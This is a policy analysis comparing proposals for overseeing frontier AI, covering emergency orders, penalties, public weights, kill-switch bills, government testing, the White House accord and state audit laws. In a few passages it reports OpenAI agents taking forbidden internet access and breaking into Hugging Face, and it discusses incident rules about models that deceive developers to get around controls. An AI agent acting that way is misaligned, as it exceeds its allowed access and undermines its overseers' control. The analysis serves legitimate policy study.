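The order's test also differs from the one IVOs would apply. An IVO would ask whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, while the definition of an imminent risk doesn't mention benefits. Corran's model could therefore pass Garrick's assessment and still face an emergency order. It could also fail the assessment without facing one, if the Secretary thought the danger was real but not imminent.

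Under a better definition, a risk would be imminent if it could plausibly cause a catastrophe before the ordinary process of assessment and correction could deal with it. An IVO can take months to get a developer to fix a problem, so this definition would still let the Secretary act well before an attack began.

### The cost of disobeying an order

A developer that violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. For one violation lasting 30 days, the maximum would be:

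$10 million × 30 = $300 million

Corran averages $500 million in revenue a quarter, so $300 million would be 60 percent of it. The leading developers are much bigger. Fortune reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and $300 million is less than 2 percent of that, or about a day and a half of revenue. A company of that size could make more than $10 million a day from a model it was supposed to suspend.

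The government might be able to count several violations at once. If Corran violated the order by continuing to sell the model, use it internally and train it, the maximum penalty for 30 days could reach $900 million. Courts might disagree about whether those were three violations or one.

For the richest companies, the criminal penalty probably matters more than the civil one, because few executives would risk prosecution, even if they may be willing to risk their company's money. The July text makes willful violations a crime, and a developer that had received a written order would find it hard to argue that it had kept selling the model by accident. Congress could also tie the civil penalty to revenue, so that it would deter a company as large as Anthropic without bankrupting one like Corran.

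### The November update

Hashim and colleagues say Trahan's November update would still let the government block dangerous models. They consider it the least prescriptive of the three current proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. The update may have changed the July text's time limits, burden of proof and penalties.

Under the July text, a Secretary who did nothing could leave a state with few rules of its own to enforce against a frontier developer. The update reportedly would not displace stronger state laws, so a state that had them could keep enforcing them.

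### Models with public weights

An emergency order works best on a model that customers can reach only over the internet, because Corran could not recall weights it had published.

The terabyte of weights from the earlier example would take only about two and a quarter hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. That one connection could download the model 32 times within the 72 hours Garrick has to refer the risk. Thousands of people might download a popular model on its first day. The Secretary's power covers what a frontier developer does with a model, so it would not clearly reach those people.

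The July text does little to prevent this, because Corran could publish the weights and the required public report on the same day. Garrick, Corran's IVO, might learn of the plan earlier through its continuous work, but a smaller developer would have no IVO.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the same problem. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut off those systems. No developer can keep that ability over copies on other people's computers.

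The kill switch bill would fill a gap for models that developers run themselves, because an order to shut down a model is useless if the company can't carry it out. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. But if Congress passed both bills as they stood in July, that power could conflict with the FRONTIER Act's rule that only the Secretary of Commerce may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

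The case for requiring approval is strongest for publishing weights. Congress could let developers sell access to a model as soon as they liked, but require approval before they published its weights. If Congress also made them wait six months after the model first went on sale, officials could look at how customers had used it, and testers would have time to fine-tune it and try to remove its safeguards. Researchers and small companies that depend on public weights would be worse off, because they would have to use older models in the meantime, but they would still get the weights of any approved model.

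### The Senate negotiators' draft

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would cover only the most advanced models and would override state AI laws.

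John Thune, the Senate majority leader, ran the talks with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government should have. Cruz said the work was about biological and nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would leave out loss of control. Klobuchar said any deal must require developers to work with government experts to test models.

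Unlike an emergency power, a duty of care would apply before anyone has found a particular danger. A company that ignored a cheap safeguard could be in breach even if its model's benefits outweighed the risk. But a court may need years to work out what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and a catastrophe may happen before then.

The plan to override state laws met immediate opposition. In its 16 September letter to Thune and other senators, the coalition that included ARI asked Congress to set a strong national minimum and let states go further. It warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The states would give up a great deal if the federal law consisted mostly of a power that officials might never use.

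The timetable was also uncertain. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week, but the negotiators had not published a text by 14 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on three other proposals: Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and Hawley's safety bill.

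### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk, but would make it harder for the government to act on a bad result. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Department of Commerce could not block a model itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found.

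The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Commerce would surely tell the judge about that harm, but if the law lists only the harms of blocking a model, the judge is more likely to give those more weight.

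| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Who would have to start a court case |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce, by an emergency order | The developer, after any hearing |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, by a decision to block | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | Commerce |

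Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. Nat Purser of AVERI said a law that displaces many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and Calvin thought it would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now.

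Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. The July text has little on these subjects. Anthropic also had a reason to distrust officials. Hashim says a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

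Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other problems. He answered part of the criticism but didn't commit Anthropic to letting Commerce act before a court does.

A better compromise than going to court first is to let the Secretary suspend a model for two weeks and require a court to approve anything longer. Judges can act within days in an emergency, but Commerce might need weeks to turn secret intelligence or an IVO's technical findings into a case that would persuade a judge with no background in AI, and the model would stay in use in the meantime. The two-week limit would restrict the damage a hostile Secretary could do, and a dangerous model would be offline while the judge decided.

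### Objections to requiring approval

The objections to approval carry the most weight for models that developers sell only online, since officials could still switch those off after release.

The most obvious one is delay. Take the earlier model with $2 billion in yearly benefits. Waiting 90 days would cost about $493 million. Now suppose that one model in ten has a flaw that raises its expected loss in the first year from $1 billion to $4 billion, and that a review finds and fixes half of these flaws. The average saving per model would be:

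0.1 × 0.5 × $3 billion = $150 million

On these guesses, the review is worth the wait only if it takes less than about 27 days. But if a rival already sells a model almost as good, and Corran's adds only $200 million a year, a 90-day wait costs about $49 million and is easily worth it. An IVO that had followed the model through training could also finish much sooner than one that first saw it when Corran applied. Developers should be able to release small safety fixes without waiting.

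Political misuse is a more serious objection. Under an approval law, an official who wanted to punish Corran could ask for one more test, whereas the July text would require the official to make a written finding and defend it. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal could reduce the danger of an approval law, but they would not fully protect a company from an administration determined to hurt it.

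However, a company may need the White House's informal approval even without a statute. Such a company might be safer under a statute, because it could at least show a judge the rules that officials had broken. A statute would also make it easier to notice if officials approved a favored company's model too readily.

Requiring approval could also help the biggest companies. Corran could keep selling its older models while it waited. Ardley, which spends about $1 billion a year on AI and has very little revenue, would spend about $247 million during a 90-day review. The July text's spending tests keep small companies out of the upper tiers, but they would not help a start-up whose only product was a frontier model that needed approval. A faster review for a company's first model would be better than an exemption, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's.

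The last objection is that foreign developers would catch up. If American companies were six months ahead, a four-week review before each release would use up about 15 percent of that lead, and a 90-day review about half. But a rule on release would delay sales more than research, because Corran could still use the new model internally to build the next one. That limits the competitive disadvantage, but the rule would not reduce the risks of internal use.

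A foreign developer might also publish the weights of an equally dangerous model, in which case blocking Corran's would achieve less. The July text is unclear about how much this should matter. It counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help is "not publicly available", which could excuse Corran's model if a foreign one already offered the same help. But its separate exception for public information applies only if people can get the information from something other than a foundation model. Congress should apply that limit to both provisions, because otherwise one dangerous foreign model could excuse every later American model that offered the same help.

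## Government testing and voluntary commitments

American developers already let the government test many of their strongest models before release, although no statute requires it. Instead of relying on private auditors, Congress could give government testers a legal right of access and enough staff to use it. It could also leave testing voluntary, as the Trump administration has done so far.

### CAISI's agreements

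The Commerce Department's testing office, now called CAISI, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It has since renegotiated both, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that the developers still had not released.

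Developers often give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that it can see what the model would do for someone who got around them. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities. A government chemist could therefore compare a model's answer about a nerve agent with secret information about how such weapons work, which few private auditors could do.

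CAISI tests models for national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and weapons. The tests don't show whether a company followed its frontier AI framework or gave its safety team enough time. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer could still release a model despite a worrying result.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump added a second, more secretive process through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary review framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted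 partners", whom the company and the government choose together. One aim is to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses before criminals get similar tools.

If Corran gave the government access to a covered model on 1 March 2027, its partners could have the model by 31 March. The order doesn't specify how long Corran should then wait before selling it to everyone else.

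CAISI has no formal role in this process. The order only requires the agencies to consult Commerce, through the director of NIST, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the department wouldn't discuss CAISI's absence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers are a serious alternative to both government staff and IVOs because they already have secure facilities and their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on fees from developers.

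The framework that followed seems to cover more than hacking. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies share the review and encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version, which should reduce the risk of testing an outdated checkpoint.

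During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and fewer employees could use it. If this limit applies to the developer's own staff, the framework restricts internal use more than the July text of the FRONTIER Act does.

The framework excludes open models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, the only kind of release the government can't undo.

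The White House finished the framework in early August but wouldn't disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, but Fortune (2026) found that the public and much of the industry still didn't know its thresholds or who the trusted partners were. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

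Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. That doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners, or any appeals process. A company that gets a powerful model a month early has an advantage over its competitors, who should be able to find out why it qualified.

### Can a company refuse?

A company can formally refuse, because the order's section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", and two cases from that same month suggest that refusing could harm the company.

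On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that the letter required an export license before any foreign person could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert records that Commerce ended the restriction on 30 June.

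By then two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, though Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. The general release followed on 9 July.

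Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source said the administration had given OpenAI the green light, while a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted." OpenAI also called its limited preview voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Legally, it probably was, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce force a competitor's best models off the market, and Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6.

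Most plausibly, a leading developer can refuse a test but can't count on the government to leave the company alone afterward. If Corran earned half its revenue from a model and had to turn it off for 18 days, it would lose about $50 million. Most companies would accept a two-week delay to avoid that risk.

Corran might eventually win in court. Mayer Brown explains that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access. That suggests the department didn't already have this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. But a lawsuit usually takes much longer than 18 days, so the government can do a lot of damage with an order before a judge rejects it.

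Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as secret and issued without warning. An emergency order under the July text would be fairer to Anthropic because it would come with a written finding and a right to a hearing. It would also be better for the public because the Secretary could address the danger directly instead of treating every foreign user as the problem.

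### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company committed to put technical safety controls in place, have an internal team monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review whether it was complying.

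The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

| What each company would do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Put an outside auditor under contract | End of December 2026 |
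| Say how and when it will introduce its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | End of January 2027 |

The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. Corran could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for an audit that starts the following summer. The contract could cover the whole company or only one model and a few documents, and either would fulfill Corran's promise. The internal controls have a similar gap, because they must monitor "key areas" that the parties have not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The problem is worse because, as Desai complains, the accord doesn't define a qualified or independent auditor.

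The deadlines are also in an odd order. Each company would hire its auditor a month before it had to have minimum standards for its controls, so at first the auditor might have little to check except the company's existing framework. Hiring the auditor first could still be useful if the auditor exposed weak standards early. But an auditor who helps to write the standards shouldn't later judge whether they are good enough.

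The accord is still nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that broke its promise might face a lawsuit for deceiving consumers, but the promise is so vague that few actions would clearly break it. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but is not one of the accord's six signers, and it is not required to join. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

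The best argument for the accord is that it should put auditors under contract about three months after the signing, whereas the first IVO report under the July text might not have come until January 2029. Those auditors would learn how frontier companies work and which records are missing, and Congress could use their experience in writing a law. For that to happen, each company should publish its auditor's name and level of access, the scope of the audit and the date of the report. Publishing these details would not reveal a trade secret, and refusing would make a company's audit look much less credible.

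### The SAFE AI Act draft

Corran could not opt out of testing under the SAFE AI Act draft. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Commerce could also set binding safety standards and block a release. The evaluators would have to test a model before any use, including use by Corran's own engineers.

Evaluators who work at a company every day could notice things that a visitor would miss. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI team saw some forbidden internet access by its agents weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A government evaluator working alongside that team might have heard about it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants for a similar reason.

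But people who work inside a company can come to share its views. In 2009 an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that its bank examiners had deferred too much to the banks they supervised. The nuclear commission limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant. The SAFE AI Act should likewise limit how long evaluators stay at one company, perhaps to two or three years, and should make them wait before taking a job at a company they examined.

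Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law on 1 March 2027, they would start around September 2028, and a company that released six models a year would release nine in the meantime. The government needs some of that time to hire good evaluators. But CAISI already has testing agreements with leading developers, so Congress could make testing access mandatory on the day the law passed and phase in the standards and the power to block releases later.

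### Testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would move faster, giving the Energy Department 90 days to start a testing program for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The tests would cover loss of control, use of a model as a weapon, threats to infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties and competition, a much wider range than CAISI's.

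Under the bill, the department would try to break through each model's safeguards at least as skillfully as a real attacker. It would also arrange independent assessments by outsiders where feasible, but would stay in charge.

The bill bans a developer from deploying a covered model, or publishing its weights, unless the developer complies with the program. Compliance seems to require taking part in the tests but not passing them. Corran could hand over everything the department asked for, do badly on the tests, and apparently still release the model. The results would help Congress decide what to do next. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to propose a permanent system, which could include licensing. It would also have to develop options for nationalization in case the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise.

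Collecting evidence before writing permanent rules makes sense, especially when experts disagree about where to set a threshold. But if a test found a serious danger in the first year, the government would have to rely on another law to stop the release. The program would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The minimum fine for violations would be $1 million a day. Biometric Update thought this was high enough to hurt even the largest companies, but their revenue has since grown a great deal. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the minimum fine would have been about half a percent of that. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would work better because it would rise as revenue grew.

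The article also quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who considers testing before deployment important but "not enough" and wants companies to report harmful events afterward. The bill has no standing system for such reports. This omission is more serious than it seemed in 2025, given how badly tests predicted the break-ins of 2026.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI, whose own models would be tested, proposed a different plan for mandatory testing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June. This is the blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology criticized for relying so heavily on CAISI's capacity. It would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise to do it. The evaluation would cover what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains.

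CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't stop a launch. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, the developer could launch without a penalty. OpenAI would add a yearly compliance audit and periodic assessments by CAISI-certified private firms, partly to track models in internal use and AI systems that speed up the development of better ones. OpenAI has since repeated that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models.

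Critics sometimes underestimate how much publishing the findings would matter. If CAISI announced that Corran's model could help someone make a nerve agent, customers might leave and employees might protest. Corran would also struggle to claim in court that it hadn't known. These pressures may be enough for an ordinary risk, but the Institute for Security and Technology argues that neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit would undo the harm from a catastrophe.

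The deadline is an even weaker part of the plan. Suppose CAISI has enough testers to examine three models in a month but receives five. Two would go on sale without a finished evaluation, and they might be the most dangerous of the five. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests giving CAISI a limited extension. A 30-day extension would be reasonable if CAISI had to tell Congress each time it used one.

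Another of its criticisms is about who designs the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods together with the developers, using measurements that they supply. CAISI has to do this to some extent, because much of the expertise is inside the companies. It should publish as much of its methodology as it safely can, have outsiders check it, and write the final version itself. Otherwise a developer could help set a danger threshold just above what its next model can do.

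Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a stricter system modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October departed from this proposal and would have required Commerce to ask a court first.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government can build a good testing team. Britain set it up in November 2023 after initially investing £100 million in the taskforce that became the institute. That sum is more than ten times CAISI's 2026 budget, though Britain spread it over several years. AISI has published its tests of Mythos Preview and its work on token budgets, which are among the most useful evidence about what evaluations can miss.

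AISI could do this partly because it hired technical staff on unusually good terms. In 2025 it advertised research jobs that paid up to about £145,000, far above most British civil service salaries but well below what a leading developer might offer. Some researchers evidently accept lower pay to do public service and get early access to the most advanced models.

However, developers give AISI access voluntarily, and AISI can't block a release. A company that disliked AISI's findings could delay giving it the next model, or give it less time. AISI also doesn't audit a developer's whole organization, so its published hacking tests provide little evidence of whether somebody could steal the weights. Government testers can also cause accidents, as AISI did when it gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet.

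### Government testers or licensed auditors?

These arrangements differ most in whether a company can refuse and whether a bad result can stop a release:

| Arrangement | Who tests or audits | Can the company refuse? | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Yes | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Several federal agencies | Legally yes, but at some risk | Not under the order itself |
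| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Yes | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | No | Yes |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | No | Apparently not by itself |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, plus private assessors | No | No |
| AISI | AISI | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A licensed IVO, for very large developers | No | Only through an emergency order |

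Government testers have a clear advantage over private auditors in access to classified information. A private auditor can get clearances for a small team, but an agency may still hesitate to show that team its most sensitive intelligence. CAISI's advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the clearances and data-sharing arrangements it would need don't yet exist in usable form.

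It is harder to say whether a government tester would be more independent than an IVO. A government tester doesn't need Corran's fees, which are the strongest reason for an IVO to be lenient. But it is exposed to pressure from politicians. In November 2026, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, apparently CAISI under a new name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That arrangement would make it easier for a White House to seek a favorable result for one company or a damaging one for another.

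An IVO's bias would usually favor its client, so the Under Secretary could partly correct for it. Political bias is harder to predict because it could favor or harm a company depending on who was in power. But a civil servant who resists pressure may keep the job, whereas an IVO that resists may lose the client. Evaluators of either kind may have worked for a developer or hope to work for one.

The government could afford to close the pay gap. Testing every release from the five very large developers would take about 16 people, assuming each developer makes six releases a year and each release takes 24 weeks of staff time. Paying each tester $600,000 would cost $9.6 million a year, about the price of two of the $5 million private audits. However, federal pay rules generally don't allow salaries that high. Faster hiring procedures of the kind OpenAI proposes would bring people in sooner but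 wouldn't raise their salaries.

Government testing could also start sooner, because CAISI could expand its existing program while the Under Secretary writes the licensing rules. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for government assessors while there are few frontier labs. It concedes that the workload may grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, and it considers a mix of public and private assessment reasonable.

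A single government office can fall behind when several companies launch in the same month, while separate IVOs could work on all the launches at once. Government evaluators would have to work inside Corran to know its systems as well as its IVO does.

A government tester is harder to hold accountable for poor work than an IVO. The Under Secretary can revoke an IVO's license, but CAISI has no license to revoke. Congress can question CAISI's director and cut its budget, though a budget cut would probably make the testing worse. Victims of a catastrophe would have trouble suing the government for a careless test, as they would an IVO under the July text. If one office tests every model, it may also make the same mistake about all of them.

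Secrecy could hide such mistakes for years. Under the July text, Corran would have to publish a redacted copy of its IVO's report, while the executive order has produced a framework that the public can't read. A law that relied on government testers should require them to publish redacted reports too, and should have an outside team repeat some of their tests. That team would need security clearances, so it could come from one of the federally funded research centers.

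The case for government testing is strongest for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where the facts are often secret and a mistake could kill thousands of people. IVOs are better suited to the slower work of examining a whole company, including its records, security and how its managers make decisions. CAISI could sensibly run the classified tests and give the IVO only a short conclusion, such as whether the model provides significant help with making a nerve agent. The IVO could then judge whether Corran's safeguards were strong enough without learning how to make the agent.

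## Audit laws in the states and the European Union

Congress hasn't decided between government testers and private auditors, but Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly private audits of the biggest frontier developers. Gov. JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York have similar laws without an audit requirement. The European Union relies on a voluntary code under which companies agree to have outsiders test their models. None of these measures requires a developer to get an outsider's approval before releasing a model.

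### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later. The requirement applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. If a company first meets these criteria after the requirement starts, it has 90 days before the requirement applies to it.

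Corran, which averages $2 billion a year, would need an auditor. Bexcombe would too if it received its $2 billion evenly over three years, but Ardley would not. The Act has no spending test, so a retailer with $10 billion in sales that spent $400 million on one frontier model would need an auditor in Illinois but not under the July text.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires the company to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, report publicly on each new or substantially modified model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. It also bans false statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check compliance with them.

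The Illinois audit checks only compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Like the yearly auditor in the July text, the Illinois auditor reports on substantial compliance, material deviations and internal controls. The report must recommend improvements where the company fell short, and the review of controls includes whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The rules on access are much the same as in the July text.

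Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. If those officials ask for the full report, the company can apparently keep the redactions. The July text has a nearly identical provision, which its sponsors probably took from Illinois.

Independence means that the auditor and the company have no financial interest in each other and that the auditor's pay doesn't depend on the result. The company still chooses the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as under the July text. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the provisions are well written but that a state government can't run such a complex program. The Act requires "demonstrated competence" and "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards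 exist yet for frontier AI, and the Act doesn't explicitly authorize any agency to write them.

Companies don't have to publish their frameworks under the Act until 1 January 2028, the day the audit duty begins, so an auditor who started that month would have few records to check. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit report. If Corran hired its auditor in December 2028, the public might not see anything until well into 2029. However, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay before the audit duty begins gives people about a year and a half to build up the necessary expertise.

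A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, which is tiny next to the leading developers' revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act doesn't let Illinois suspend a model or make a company follow the auditor's recommendations, so the law depends heavily on companies being embarrassed by a bad report.

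### California and New York

Gov. Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act became law that December. Both laws require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, but the law firm Cooley says neither requires an independent audit.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, then dropped it before the final vote. A large developer in either state now only has to disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing its model, and it can comply by truthfully reporting that none were.

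Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without verification, California would probably catch only flagrant violations. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in brief, general terms. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules and could demand more detail. But Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as Commerce could.

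The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions.

SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet about what it has changed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to gather that evidence. California trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. So far, relying on companies has gone better than checking their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and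 prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It leaves some basic questions open, such as how detailed a framework should be.

The government might not learn enough under the states' incident rules. Under the definition that California and Illinois share, stolen weights or a loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that California's law didn't require it to report the break-in, one of the year's most important AI incidents. The July text would at least cover stolen weights even if nobody is hurt.

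### Groundwork for auditors

According to CIO Dive, Newsom signed two more bills in September 2026: SB 813, which creates a voluntary system for independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. AB 1405 also bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California still doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Illinois does, but it doesn't license or register auditors, so an Illinois audit by a firm on California's registry would be better than what either state's law provides alone.

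Virginia has ordered a study of how the state could license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Earlier versions of the legislation would have created the licenses immediately, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A Michigan bill would require outside audits, but CSIS considers it far from passing and thinks legislators may soften it, as happened in California.

California may soon go further with AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the bill as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) apparently describes the same bill, under which independent auditors would work inside the companies. If the bill passes, California will have both the auditors and a reason for developers to hire them.

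### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A model trained with at least 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and the Commission can also place smaller models in this category. According to CSIS, companies must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against attack.

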